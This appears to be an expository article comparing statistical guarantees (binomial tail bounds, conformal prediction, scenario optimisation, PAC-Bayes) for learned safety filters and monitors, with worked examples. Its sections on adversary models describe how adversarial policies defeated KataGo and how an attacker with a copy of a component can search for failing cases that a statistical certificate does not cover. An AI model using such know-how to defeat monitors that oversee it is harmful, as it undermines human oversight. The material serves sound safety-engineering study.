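# Statistical guarantees for learned safety components: PAC-Bayes bounds, conformal prediction and scenario optimisation compared

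## Learned safety components and the simplest guarantee about them

A learned safety component is a part of an automated system that engineers train from data instead of writing by hand, and its job is to keep the system safe. It might be a neural network that estimates whether a car can still avoid a collision, or a small language model that checks a shopping agent's choices against the user's budget. Training produces an approximation that will be right about most situations and wrong about some, and nobody can tell from the network's weights how often it will be wrong.

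Engineers therefore test such components and use statistical theory to turn the results into an upper limit on the failure rate. Conformal prediction, scenario optimisation and PAC-Bayes theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") all serve this purpose. They are easiest to understand next to an older, simpler calculation, in which a tester runs a finished component on fresh cases, counts the failures, and works out how high the true failure rate could be.

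### How a safety filter works

A safety filter is a mechanism that monitors a system's proposed actions at run time and replaces the unsafe ones. In *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, a tutorial for control engineers, Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) divide a filter into a fallback policy, a monitor and an intervention scheme. The fallback policy is the behaviour the filter switches to in an emergency, such as hard braking. The monitor predicts whether each action proposed by the ordinary controller will lead to failure. The intervention scheme is the rule that lets an action through if it passes the monitor and otherwise substitutes a safe one.

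The monitor has the difficult task, because an action that does no immediate harm can be fatal a few seconds later. If a car is approaching stopped traffic at speed, for example, accelerating causes no collision at that instant but may leave too little distance to brake. So the monitor has to predict whether the fallback would still succeed *after* the proposed action.

If that prediction is always right, safety follows by induction. Suppose the car starts in a state from which braking would keep it safe. The filter passes an action only if braking would still work afterwards. If it blocks the action, it brakes, which works from the current state by assumption. Either way, braking will also work from the next state, so the same argument applies at every later step, however poor the ordinary controller is.

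The simplest intervention scheme is a switch. Wang and colleagues note that a switch can make a system jerk back and forth when the controller keeps pushing towards the edge of the safe region. To avoid this, some filters instead compute, at every step, the action closest to the proposed one that passes the safety check.

### Why the learned parts are only approximate

For a small system, engineers can compute the monitor almost exactly. They lay a grid over all possible states and work out, for each one, how far from failure the system would stay under the best possible control. The amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables, so this method is infeasible for most systems of interest. Engineers usually use a neural network to approximate the same quantity instead.

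One common method trains the network to satisfy a differential equation that the exact answer is known to obey, but training can only check the equation at sampled states. In Wang and colleagues' example, a simulated race car with five state variables, each training step checks the equation at 16,000 points and its boundary condition at another 4,000. Between those points, the network interpolates. *ConDR* (2026), which presents a more cautious way of training such networks, notes that the result is exact only if the remaining error is zero over the whole domain, and that an error in the wrong direction makes unsafe states look safe. Ordinary training does not favour errors in the harmless direction. Jang and Xiao (2026), in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, found this especially troublesome when one network has to cover many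 arrangements of obstacles, because it gives false "safe" verdicts for rare arrangements without any sign of error.

The same thing happens when the monitor is a language model. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) trained a one-billion-parameter model to act as both monitor and fallback for an agent that steers a simulated car from text descriptions. It did far better than general-purpose models prompted to do the same job, but 18.8% of its test drives still ended in failure, compared with 13.2% for a version with direct access to the simulator's true state. The monitor's particular weakness was overestimating its own fallback. It flagged only 56% of the proposed actions from which the fallback would have failed to recover. Such an error breaks the induction above, because the filter has let the car into a state from which braking no longer works.

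### The proposal for human–AI safety filters

Safety filters come from robotics and aviation, where the state of the system is a short list of positions and speeds. *Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) proposed extending them to AI systems that interact with people. In the paper's example, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food. If the chatbot suggests putting the food in a bowl, no harm has occurred yet, but the child may then put a metal bowl in the microwave. A filter should catch this early and change the advice to specify a microwave-safe bowl.

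Formally, they treat the conversation as a game. The state is the AI's internal representation of the interaction, the actions are its outputs, and a failure is any state in which the AI assesses that a critical human need has gone unmet. The human's next move is unknown, so a "virtual adversary" plays the human's part and picks the worst behaviour that the operating assumptions allow. A cautious designer can allow every action a person could take, while a more permissive one can exclude, for instance, people who knowingly harm themselves. Their central theorem repeats the induction argument. If the filter works as specified and the starting state passes the monitor, the system stays out of failure for any task behaviour of the AI and any *allowed* behaviour of the human.

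The components would be learned, though, and therefore approximate. Bajcsy and Fisac address this in a single sentence, naming PAC-Bayes theory, adversarial conformal prediction and scenario optimisation as ways to keep a high-confidence guarantee for all human behaviours that the operating assumptions allow.

A guarantee over "all allowed behaviours" is a worst-case claim, whereas each of the three tools, in its basic form, uses a sample of behaviours to draw conclusions about others from the same source. Whether a tool can support the worst-case claim depends on what kind of adversary produces the behaviour. Bajcsy and Fisac acknowledge a related limit in their closing statement on broader impact. They say that learned systems will probably have to rely on statistical assurances for the foreseeable future, and that these fall short of a proof that failure is impossible while the assumptions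 hold. They add that even high-confidence assurances do not rule out "black swan" events, which are extremely improbable and potentially catastrophic.

### Testing a finished component

The simplest certificate needs no theory of how the component works. The tester keeps the component unchanged, runs it N times on fresh cases, and counts the failures, k. Each run, called a rollout, is one complete test from a starting situation to its end.

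The tester first has to define failure, and a poor definition can make the test useless. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) presents an acceptance test for control policies that a buyer cannot look inside. The paper notes that a policy can avoid every safety violation by ending its episodes immediately, so the test counts a rollout as a failure if it breaks the safety limit or does not reach the goal.

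The tester also needs a distribution: a definite random procedure that generates starting situations, disturbances and the behaviour of anyone else involved. The violation probability, p, is the chance that a fresh case from this distribution is a failure. It is a fixed number that nobody knows. The fraction k/N estimates it, but an estimate can be too low by luck, and a safety case needs a limit with a known chance of being wrong. Hence the standard form of the claim:

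*With confidence 1−β, the violation probability is at most ε.*

The risk level ε is the highest probability of failure that the certificate permits in future cases. β is the chance that the rollouts already tested happened to include so few failures that this limit is false. In "probably approximately correct", "probably" refers to β and "approximately" to ε.

### The binomial tail bound

If the rollouts are independent and all come from the same distribution, the number of failures follows the binomial distribution, like the number of heads in N tosses of a biased coin. The chance of seeing k or fewer failures is

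$$B(k; N, p) = \sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{N}{j}\, p^{j} (1-p)^{N-j}.$$

For any k below N, this chance falls as p rises, because a worse component is less likely to produce a good-looking result. The tester takes the observed k and raises p until the chance of a result this good has dropped to β. The value of p at that point is the limit:

$$B(k; N, \varepsilon) = \beta.$$

This recipe is wrong with probability at most β, which can be shown as follows. For a fixed true p, the limit is too low, and the certificate therefore false, exactly when the observed count k has B(k; N, p) < β. Since B grows with k, either no count satisfies this inequality or every count up to some largest k\* does. In the first case the certificate is never false. In the second it is false only if the tests yield k\* or fewer failures, which has probability B(k\*; N, p) < β. The proof uses no approximation and holds for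 every p and any component.

This is the binomial tail bound, also called the Clopper–Pearson bound or the holdout bound. Statistical software usually computes it as the equivalent 1−β quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters k+1 and N−k. *Improving Generalization Bounds for VC Classes Using the Hypergeometric Tail Inversion* (2021) goes through a proof from a 2005 tutorial by John Langford and repeats his assessment that the theorem is "essentially perfectly tight".

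When no rollout fails, the sum has only one term. Setting (1−ε)^N equal to β and solving gives

$$\varepsilon = 1 - \beta^{1/N},$$

which *Sample Compression Unleashed* (2024) derives in the equivalent form 1 − exp(−ln(1/β)/N). For small ε this is very nearly ln(1/β)/N, a formula simple enough to use in one's head. At β = 0.05 the numerator is almost exactly 3, so a hundred clean tests support a limit of about 3%.

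### A worked example

For example, a team runs a driving agent with a learned safety filter through 10,000 independent simulated rollouts, and 3 end in a collision. The team accepts a one-in-a-thousand chance (β = 0.001) of issuing a false certificate.

The observed failure rate is 0.0003. Solving B(3; 10,000, ε) = 0.001 numerically gives ε ≈ 0.001306. As a check, the probabilities of exactly 0, 1, 2 and 3 failures at that rate are about 0.000002, 0.000028, 0.000181 and 0.000789, which add up to 0.001. A component with that failure rate would fail about 13 times in 10,000 rollouts on average, so it would be very unlikely to fail 3 times or fewer.

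The limit is more than four times the observed rate, and no valid method can shrink it much with the same data. The textbook shortcut treats the failure count as normally distributed and gives 0.00084. But a component with a true failure rate of 0.00084 yields 3 or fewer failures about 3% of the time, about thirty times as often as the team's β permits. With zero failures, the shortcut gives a limit of exactly zero, which is absurd. GS and colleagues reject it because it is least reliable when failures are rare, as they are in safety testing. Hoeffding's inequality, a general-purpose bound for averages, is valid but gives 0.019 on the same data, fourteen times as high as necessary. For pass/fail outcomes, *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021) advises always using the exact binomial result.

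The 99.9% confidence describes the reliability of the test procedure, not the probability that p lies below 0.0013. For this particular agent, p is a fixed number that either lies below the limit or doesn't. If a thousand teams each tested a system in this way, on average at most one would end up with a false certificate. Coppola and Mazo (2025) insist on this interpretation in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, where they dispute several published safety certificates that rest on conformal prediction.

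### What the certificate assumes

The proof holds only if the component stays fixed. If the team studies the 3 collisions and retrains the monitor, the retrained monitor has no certificate until the team tests it on fresh rollouts. Choosing the best of several monitors by their test results also invalidates the certificate. Suppose the team tests 1,000 monitors, each with a failure rate slightly above the limit, on 10,000 rollouts each. About one will record 3 or fewer failures by luck, and the team will want to ship it even though its true failure rate is above the limit.

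The guarantee also needs the rollouts to be i.i.d., meaning drawn independently from the same distribution. GS and colleagues reset their simulator to a fresh random state before every episode and draw new noise each time, so nothing carries over from one test to the next. If all 10,000 rollouts had shared a single randomly chosen weather setting, the team would have tested only that kind of weather.

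Some methods need only a weaker condition, exchangeability. Cases are exchangeable if reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable, but exchangeable cases need not be independent. For example, the rollouts that share one weather setting are not independent, but they are exchangeable because none of them has a special place in the sequence. Basic conformal prediction requires only that the calibration cases (the ones used to set a threshold) and the new case be exchangeable together, but it gives a weaker kind of guarantee in return.

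That weaker kind is a marginal guarantee, which holds on average over both the calibration data and the new case. The binomial tail bound gives the stronger kind, a calibration-conditional guarantee, which holds with confidence 1−β for the data actually drawn. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak, 2026) gives the formula for how much a conformal procedure's true error rate varies from one calibration set to the next. For 999 i.i.d. calibration cases with continuous scores and a target error rate (α) of 1%, the formula implies that about 46% of calibration sets leave a true error rate above 1%, even though the average across sets is 1%. A team that has only one calibration set and wants a guarantee for that set needs the calibration-conditional kind.

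Both kinds of guarantee require future cases to resemble the tests, and an adversary does the most harm by breaking this requirement. The 3 collisions show that failing situations exist. An adversary who can choose the situation has no reason to draw it at random from the team's distribution and can recreate one of the three, so the figure of 0.0013 gives no protection against such an attack.

### How many tests a certificate takes

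With no failures at all, the number of rollouts required is ln(1/β) divided by −ln(1−ε), rounded up.

| | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.05 | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| β = 0.001 | 688 | 6,905 | 69,075 |
| β = 0.000001 | 1,375 | 13,809 | 138,149 |

Increasing the confidence by lowering β from 0.001 to one in a million only doubles the number of rollouts required, but lowering the risk level ε by a factor of ten requires ten times as many. In the driving example, with 10,000 rollouts and 3 failures, the same change in β raises the upper limit on the failure probability from 0.0013 to 0.0021.

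Each failure increases the number of rollouts needed to meet a given threshold. Under GS and colleagues' acceptance rule, a policy passes only if its computed limit is no higher than the buyer's threshold. If the threshold were 0.001, the driving agent would be rejected, even though its observed failure rate is less than a third of that. With three failures, it would have needed roughly 13,060 rollouts to pass. The team can't now run another 3,060, or keep testing until the limit is low enough, because the proof assumes that N was fixed in advance.

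These numbers also quantify Bajcsy and Fisac's worry about black swans. If a catastrophe happens once in 100,000 rollouts, a test campaign of 10,000 rollouts has about a 90% chance of missing it. To certify a rate below one in 100,000 at β = 0.001, the team would need about 691,000 rollouts without a failure, and a widely used system could run through that many cases in a day.

### What the other three tools add

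The binomial bound is simple, and Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, remarks that several researchers have found it "surprisingly difficult to beat". The reason to consider other methods is that the bound only evaluates a finished component. It does not help build the component, and the rollouts used for evaluation cannot also be used for training.

Conformal prediction uses the test cases to set a threshold, such as the danger score at which a monitor should raise the alarm, so that the miss rate stays near a chosen target even if the underlying score is poor. Scenario optimisation treats each sampled case as a constraint that the component's design must satisfy, and bounds how often the finished design will violate a new constraint. PAC-Bayes theory certifies a policy on the same data that trained it, but the guarantee weakens the further training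 moves the policy from a starting point chosen before anyone saw the data.

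## Stating the claim and the adversary before testing

A testing team has to say what a violation probability is a fraction of. Before running any tests, the team should write down the unit of sampling, what counts as a failure, the distribution of situations, and the adversary model, which is the set or distribution of behaviours that the claim allows an opponent.

If the team settles any of these after seeing the results, the proof of the binomial bound no longer applies. Suppose it looks at the driving agent's 3 collisions in 10,000 rollouts and decides that one was the other driver's fault and shouldn't count. With 2 failures, the limit falls from 0.0013 to 0.0011, although the agent hasn't changed.

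### The unit, the failure and the distribution

The unit of sampling is whatever the tester draws afresh for each test, such as a single state, a whole rollout or a conversation. The certificate bounds the failure rate per unit. Suppose a monitor misjudges 0.13% of its decisions and a drive contains 1,000 decisions. If the errors were independent, about 73% of drives would contain at least one. In practice errors cluster, because consecutive decisions concern nearly the same situation, so the figure per drive could lie anywhere between 0.13% and 100%. A certificate per decision therefore can't replace a certificate per drive, and the team can't count 10,000 decisions from ten drives as 10,000 independent tests. For a chatbot, the natural unit is usually the conversation, since harm can build up over several messages. If the same people come back every day, the unit may have to be the user.

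The definition of failure has to be something the tester can observe. Bajcsy and Fisac's safety condition covers only the failures that the AI infers, which can differ from the real ones. A driver-assistance system can detect a collision directly, but a chatbot may have no way of knowing that a remark has hurt someone. Tests also count only the failures that the tester's labels catch. If the labels miss half of the real failures, the real violation probability can be twice the certified limit. Failure can also depend on the user's needs. The same recipe can be harmless to one user and a failure for another with a severe allergy, so each sampled case has to include the user.

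Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, give a fully specified example. Their network estimates which states are safe for three simulated cars. The unit is a starting state, made up of each car's position and heading. They draw states independently from the region the network considers safe, simulate each one under the learned controller, and count a failure if any two cars collide. In one test, 731 of 3,684,118 states failed, which supports the claim that at least 99.979% of the region is safe, with 90% confidence. One controller steers all three cars, so there is no opponent, and the starting state determines the outcome.

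That percentage applies to the distribution they sampled from, which may differ from the distribution of states that cars reach in use. A filter that intervenes only at the last moment lets cars run close to the edge of the safe region. If the network's errors cluster near that edge, cars will encounter them more often than the test suggests.

### Five adversary models

An opponent can be anything from an ordinary road user to an expert attacker, so it helps to distinguish five models of the opponent, roughly in order of strength.

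The weakest adversary is a fixed distribution of behaviour. For example, a simulator might draw other drivers' speeds and reaction times from recorded traffic. Some of these drivers will be careless, but none is trying to make this particular car crash.

The next adversary is a fixed opponent, a single policy that does aim to cause failure. *ISAACS* (Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac, 2022) trains a safety controller together with a disturbance policy that tries to defeat it, over many rounds of a simulated game. *Gameplay Filters* (Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar method to walking robots. While the robot is operating, the filter simulates a game against the learned adversary and blocks any action that would lead to a loss.

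A bounded opponent may do anything within a stated limit. In Bajcsy and Fisac's example of aircraft collision avoidance, engineers assume limits on each aircraft's thrust and angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) and plan for the worst manoeuvre within them. The limit has to cover everything that can go wrong, including errors in the engineers' model. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems* (2026) presents a planner for a four-legged robot that assumes disturbances of at most 0.5 m/s. In tests close to that limit, the disturbance and the mismatch between the planner and the walking controller could together exceed it. The robot had some shallow collisions, with an average peak depth of 4.8 cm.

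Engineers can also apply the adversary's limit to the data. In *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees*, Pantazis and Chong (2026) let an adversary alter each recorded trajectory by a bounded amount. They also calculate how much their guarantee weakens if future trajectories come from a different distribution within a stated Wasserstein distance of the original. This distance measures how far one has to move probability, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. In *Distributionally Robust Control Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Safety and Reach-Avoid Specifications* (2025), the disturbance distribution belongs to a stated set, but the controller has no information about which member of the set applies at each step.

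The arbitrary-sequence model assumes no probability distribution. Operators might calibrate a delivery robot's pedestrian monitor in a quiet spring, for example, and the robot might then encounter a street festival, a new school timetable and snow. Guarantees for this model limit the share of errors over a long run of cases.

The strongest adversary is an adaptive one, who studies the deployed component and responds to it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes programs trained specifically to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source program for the board game Go. The attackers could query a frozen copy of KataGo as often as they liked, but couldn't inspect its weights. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) puts the original attack's win rate at 97%, even though human amateurs can beat the attacking program. The attack works because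 KataGo misjudges the safety of groups of stones that form a ring. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but according to the 2022 paper, nobody was known to have exploited this weakness before.

The last two models overlap, because a guarantee that holds for every possible sequence also holds for one an attacker chooses. However, the attacker can still choose which cases make up the permitted share of errors.

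### Why "most" does not imply "every"

Let P be the distribution of behaviours in the tests, and A the set of behaviours that the operating assumptions allow. A statistical certificate has the form

$$\Pr_{h \sim P}(\text{the component fails against } h) \le \varepsilon,$$

whereas a worst-case guarantee has the form

$$\text{for every } h \in A, \text{ the component does not fail against } h.$$

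The certificate permits failures as long as they are rare under P, so it cannot imply the worst-case guarantee. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) likewise distinguishes traditional verification, which checks all of a system's behaviours, from statistical verification, which checks all but a small fraction of them.

Suppose the driving agent's true violation probability is 0.0013, and the outcome of a drive depends only on things an adversary can control, such as when another car cuts in. An adversary can then raise the crash rate from 0.13% to 100% by recreating one crashing situation in every drive. The certificate is still correct, because it only concerns drives from the team's distribution. If the outcome also depends on chance events outside the adversary's control, the crash rate will be below 100% but can still be far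 above 0.13%.

Someone with a copy of the agent and the simulator can find such a situation without any skill by running random drives until one ends in a crash. This takes 769 drives on average, and the chance of success within 2,300 drives is about 95%. A lower risk limit lengthens the search and the certification test by the same factor. Certifying a risk level ε at β = 0.001 takes about 6.9/ε rollouts without a failure, while an attacker needs about 1/ε rollouts, roughly a seventh as many, to find a failure in a component that fails at that rate.

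The order of the quantifiers also matters when a team tests against several opponents. "For each opponent, there is a 99.9% chance that the limit is correct" is a weaker claim than "there is a 99.9% chance that the limits for all opponents are correct". With a list of 1,000 opponents, the team can support the stronger claim by testing against each one at β = 0.000001, so that the chances of error add up to at most 0.001. For a limit of 0.001, this takes 13,809 clean rollouts per opponent instead of 6,905. But the team has to write the list before testing, and it can't list everything a person might say or do.

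Drawing a random opponent from the list for each rollout doesn't solve this either. If one of 1,000 equally likely opponents beats the component every time and the others never do, the violation probability is only 0.001.

### Testing against a trained adversary

When a component is tested against a trained adversary, the binomial limit on its failure rate applies only to rollouts against that adversary, because the calculation treats the adversary as part of the test conditions. The limit would cover every allowed adversary if training had found the best possible response to the deployed component, since no other could then make it fail more often. In practice, training finds an adversary that is good at causing failures, and nobody can tell from the training results whether a better one exists.

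Tseng and colleagues showed how much the choice of adversary matters in Go. KataGo's developer had added examples of the ring attack to its training, and the defended program never lost to the original adversary. If it had played 10,000 games without a loss, a tester could have validly certified a loss rate below 0.0007 against that adversary at β = 0.001. But the researchers then trained the adversary further against the defended program, using 8% as much computing power as the defence had taken, and its win rate rose from 0% to 92%.

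They also tried nine rounds of alternating attack and defence. The final program beat the adversaries from all the earlier rounds, but a new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the program's computing power, won 81% of games against it when the program used 512 search steps per move. More search helped the defence, reducing the new adversary's win rate to 4% at 4,096 steps. However, the last adversary from the nine rounds still won 42% of games when the program used 65,536 steps.

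In three of the nine rounds, the adversary did rather poorly against the program it was attacking, but the last adversary could beat those versions too. A tester who saw only the earlier results might have wrongly concluded that they were robust. Tseng and colleagues think the earlier adversaries had got stuck during training. They describe such attacks as giving a lower bound on how exploitable a system is, since a win demonstrates a real weakness but a loss may only mean that the attack was poor.

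Go might be a misleading comparison for some safety filters. A gust of wind can act on a car in far fewer ways than a game of Go can unfold, so a trained disturbance may come much closer to the worst case. But a person typing to a chatbot has far more choices, and there the Go results are more likely to be optimistic.

*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) explains that ISAACS, a robotics method, keeps a leaderboard of past opponents to reduce overfitting to any single one. *Winning a Won Game* (2026) points out that a disturbance policy trained against the safety controller need not be the worst one for the filtered system, where the ordinary controller is usually in charge. Its method therefore trains the disturbance policy further against a diverse set of controllers. The paper still calls the result "best-effort" and warns that its theoretical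 guarantees do not automatically extend to learned policies.

### What a guarantee for all allowed behaviour would need

Bajcsy and Fisac state a worst-case claim, "for all human behaviors allowed by the operational assumptions". Their formal definition requires a single AI policy that avoids failure against every allowed human policy. They count it as an advantage that nobody has to estimate how likely each behaviour is, but drawing a sample for a statistical tool reintroduces those likelihoods. They also suggest using self-play to approximate the virtual adversary, but tests against the result would only support a claim about that fixed opponent. For scenario optimisation, they cite a paper by Lin and Bansal, and its follow-up still lists worst-case disturbances as future work.

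To justify the stronger wording, a team would have to define the allowed behaviours precisely and show that real people stay within them. This is difficult in Bajcsy and Fisac's framework because the allowed set depends on the AI's own picture of the situation. If the set excludes actions that people know will harm them, and the AI is wrong about what a person understands, that person's honest mistake can fall outside the set, and the guarantee no longer applies.

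The team would also have to check every allowed response to each sampled situation, by calculation or proof. Hsu and colleagues make this check for their car at run time. They call the learned policy "untrusted" and compute forward-reachable sets, which enclose all the states the car could reach under the allowed disturbances. Their filter lets an action through only if these sets contain no collisions.

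For very simple systems, a proof can cover every case. *Consistent Model Chasing Is Minimax Optimal* (2026) studies a system with one state variable, an unknown parameter and a disturbance of at most 1 at each step. The paper proves exactly how far the state can stray in the worst case. It also reports several kinds of automated attack, none of which exceeded the proven limit. Without the proof, these failed attacks would not have ruled out a better one.

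If the team can check all allowed responses, it can count a sampled situation x as a failure whenever *any* of them makes the component fail. This is worst-case scoring, and the binomial bound then supports the claim

$$\Pr_{x \sim P}(\text{some allowed behaviour makes the component fail from } x) \le \varepsilon.$$

This covers every allowed behaviour, but only from a fraction 1−ε of starting situations. An adversary who can also choose the starting situation can search for the rest. Even this limited guarantee isn't possible for conversations without a way to define a set that contains everything a person might reasonably say. Bajcsy and Fisac describe guarantees under general, context-aware models of human behaviour as an open problem.

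## Setting an alarm threshold with conformal prediction

A safety monitor usually produces a number, and conformal prediction uses test data to set the value at which the alarm sounds. For example, a driver-assistance system might simulate the next few seconds of traffic and predict how close the nearest car will come. If the alarm sounds only when the predicted distance is below one metre, the system will miss many collisions because its predictions are imperfect. If it sounds whenever the predicted distance is below fifty metres, drivers will switch it off.

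Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators began developing conformal prediction in the late 1990s. Most applications now use split conformal prediction, which sets some data aside only for choosing the threshold.

### The procedure

The team trains the monitor, stops changing it, and then takes these steps:

1. Collect n fresh cases that ended in a collision when nobody intervened. These are the calibration cases.
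2. Give each case a nonconformity score, a number saying how unusual it looks to the model. For cases known to be collisions, the predicted distance will do, since a collision that the monitor expected to be a ten-metre miss is an unusual-looking one.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest.
4. Choose a target error rate α and take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest score as the threshold, where the brackets mean rounding up.
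5. In use, sound the alarm whenever the predicted distance is at or below the threshold.

With n = 999 and α = 0.01, the rank is 1,000 × 0.99 = 990. If the 990th smallest score is 8 metres, the alarm sounds whenever the predicted distance is 8 metres or less. The other nine calibration collisions had larger predicted distances, so the monitor would have missed them.

With too few cases, the rank in step 4 is larger than n, so no score has that rank. The threshold is then infinite and the alarm always sounds. Lindemann and colleagues give the minimum as (1−α)/α cases, which is 99 for a target of 1%.

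Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, present the method in its more usual form, which outputs a set of labels. For instance, an image classifier might return "fox squirrel or grey fox", with a guarantee that such sets include the right answer at least 90% of the time. An alarm applies the same method to two labels, "safe" and "unsafe", and sounds whenever the set includes "unsafe".

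### Why the miss rate averages α

Put a new unsafe case together with the n calibration cases. If all n+1 are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to n+1. Let k be the rank of the threshold. The monitor misses the new case only if its score exceeds the k-th smallest calibration score, which puts it among the n+1−k largest of all n+1 scores. Therefore

$$\Pr(\text{missed alarm}) \le \frac{n+1-k}{n+1} \le \alpha,$$

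where the last step holds because k is at least (n+1)(1−α). Tied scores can only lower the probability. Sun (2022), in *Conformal Methods for Quantifying Uncertainty in Spatiotemporal Data*, gives a proof along these lines and adds that, without ties, the miss probability is at most 1/(n+1) below the target. So the threshold isn't needlessly cautious.

The proof does not depend on the monitor's accuracy. If the predicted distances were random noise, the guarantee would still hold, but the alarm would have to sound almost all the time.

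### How far one calibration set can stray

The guarantee is marginal, meaning that it holds on average over calibration sets, so the miss rate for a particular set can exceed α. For i.i.d. cases without ties, the distribution of the miss rate across calibration sets is known exactly.

To see why, replace each score by the fraction of all unsafe cases that score lower. The n calibration scores then become n independent random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the threshold becomes the k-th smallest of them. That number is the coverage, the fraction of unsafe cases that the monitor will catch. The k-th smallest of n such numbers follows a Beta distribution, so

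$$\text{coverage} \sim \text{Beta}(n+1-l,\; l), \qquad l = \lfloor (n+1)\alpha \rfloor,$$

where the brackets now mean rounding down.

For n = 999 unsafe cases and α = 0.01, l is 10. The miss rate averages exactly 1% across calibration sets, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points. It is below 1.57% in 95% of calibration sets and above roughly 2.3% in one in a thousand. The 95% bound would be 3.0% with 99 unsafe cases and 1.2% with 9,999.

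A team that wants a limit for its own calibration set can choose a higher rank. Under the same conditions, the chance that the miss rate exceeds a limit ε is

$$\Pr(\text{miss rate} > \varepsilon) = B(l-1;\, n,\, \varepsilon),$$

where B is the binomial sum from the holdout bound and l is now n+1 minus the chosen rank. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* proves this and shows that the right-hand side remains a valid upper limit when scores are tied. With 999 cases, the lowest rank that keeps the miss rate under 1% with 95% confidence is the 995th. It leaves four calibration collisions above the threshold, and B(4; 999, 0.01) is 0.029, so the confidence is actually 97%.

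Simpler formulas can waste most of the data. Lindemann and colleagues' first correction, based on Hoeffding's inequality, adds √(ln(1/β)/2n) to the fraction of calibration scores that must lie below the threshold. Here that would raise the fraction from 99% to 102.9%, which no finite threshold can satisfy, so the alarm would sound constantly.

### Calibrating on unsafe cases only

Suppose one traffic situation in 200 is unsafe. If the team calibrated on all situations with a target error rate of 1%, the monitor could miss every unsafe one and still be right 99.5% of the time. The procedure above avoids this by calibrating only on unsafe cases, a method called class-conditional calibration or Mondrian conformal prediction. The proof still holds because a new unsafe case is exchangeable with the earlier unsafe ones. If the monitor misses 1% of unsafe situations, about one situation in 20,000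 is unsafe and raises no alarm.

Calibrating on unsafe cases doesn't limit false alarms. The team can calibrate a second threshold on safe cases, and Vovk recommends calibrating each label separately to control both kinds of error. But if safe and unsafe cases often have similar predicted distances, the monitor won't be able to rule out either label for some range of distances. The designer then has to decide what the car does in that range, such as slowing down gently.

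The 1% is also an average over all unsafe situations, so a monitor could catch nearly every collision in daylight and miss a tenth of those at night. The team can calibrate separately for night driving, but it then needs at least 99 night-time collisions for a 1% target. The guarantee cannot usefully be extended to every individual input. Vovk proved that, when no exact input has a positive probability of recurring, a method with such a guarantee must include each label in its prediction set almost all the time. A monitor would therefore raise an alarm at practically every input.

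A monitor that checks the road ten times a second also needs one score per rollout rather than one per check. A suitable score is the smallest distance the monitor predicted before the last moment when the fallback policy could have prevented the collision. If this distance is at or below the threshold, the alarm would have come in time. The team can compute the score from drives recorded without the filter, because the filter does not affect the drive before its first alarm.

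### A warning system for drivers and robot arms

*Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes and tests a warning system of this kind. A prediction model forecasts what will happen if nobody intervenes, and a "surrogate safety score" reduces the forecast to one number, such as the distance to the nearest car. The system keeps the scores of past cases that turned out to be unsafe. It sounds the alarm for a new case unless that case scores as safer than nearly all of them.

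The driver-alert test used an existing traffic-prediction model, Trajectron++, and two collections of recorded driving. nuScenes has 952 scenes from Boston and Singapore, each lasting 20 seconds, and the Lyft collection has about 16,000 scenes. "Unsafe" meant that another vehicle came too close, with vehicles in the direction of travel counting as closer than those to the side. Because the trajectories within a scene are related, the researchers sampled one per scene, which left 50 to 70 unsafe calibration cases in nuScenes and about 50 in the Lyft data. Over 100 random splits of the data, the average missed-alarm rate stayed within the theoretical limit. The false-alarm rate on nuScenes, the share of safe cases that triggered an alarm, was well below 1%.

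In the second test, a neural network predicted whether a robot arm's grasps of synthetic objects would succeed. This test showed more clearly that a stricter limit on missed alarms leads to more false alarms. With a target of 5%, the system missed 5% of the failed grasps and raised a false alarm on 11% of the successful ones. With a target of 10%, it missed 10% and raised false alarms on 4%. When Luo and colleagues replaced the network's predictions with random numbers, the missed-alarm rate stayed within the limit, but 90% to 95% of the successful grasps set off the alarm.

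Whether a false-alarm rate is tolerable depends on how rare unsafe situations are. If one situation in 200 is unsafe, a rate of 1% produces about two false alarms for every real one, and a rate of 11% produces about 22.

Averages over 100 splits test only the marginal guarantee. Luo and colleagues also report the variance of the missed-alarm rate between splits, which they call very low. For the Lyft data with a 4% target, the variance is 0.0019. That is a standard deviation of 4.4 percentage points, which is larger than the target itself. The Beta law and chance variation in a similarly small test set would together produce nearly that much spread. The paper is therefore right that the variance gives little sign of misses clustering together, but the variance doesn't show that any single calibration set came close to 4%.

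### Does conformal prediction need fewer unsafe cases?

Luo and colleagues' main claim is that conformal prediction can guarantee a missed-alarm rate of ε with on the order of 1/ε unsafe cases, whereas standard PAC analysis needs on the order of 1/ε². The difference matters because unsafe cases are expensive to collect.

If a warning rule uses only the ranking of the scores, and uses T unsafe cases to guarantee a miss rate of at most ε, its false-alarm rate is at least 1 − (T+1)ε. With ten unsafe cases and a 5% limit on misses, the alarm must sound in at least 45% of safe situations.

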